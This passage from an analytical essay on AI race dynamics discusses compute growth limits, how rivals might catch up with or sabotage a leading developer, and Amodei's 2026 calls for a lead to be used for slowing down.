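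Physical limits slow the leader as well. According to Epoch AI, computing capacity at the largest single site has doubled every seven months, which is very fast for construction but only about threefold a year. Horinger's buildings each took about two years to go from bare frame to full operation. Software improvements can outpace construction for a time. But turning a better model into military or economic dominance takes factories, machines and energy. This takes years, which rivals can use to catch up. The same limits make it hard for a rival short of compute to get more, so they do more to shorten a lead in software than a lead in chips.

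Rivals will also react. Companies that are behind can buy more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government that feared domination could redirect some of the rest, or attack the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance with cyberattacks on its training runs or, as a last resort, strikes on its data centres. They would have to notice the bid in time, which is harder if the leader keeps its best models private and appears to be only six months ahead.

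Amodei's 2026 essays discuss how to use a lead. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued for denying autocracies chips for a few years, so that democracies would have a buffer in which to build powerful AI more carefully. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that by September Amodei's main concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that he called on the industry to slow down. The lead needed to slow down depends on how fast followers are moving. If Anthropic really has doubled its pace and its followers haven't sped up, it could halve its speed without losing ground to them. If they have sped up just as much, slowing down would shrink its lead.
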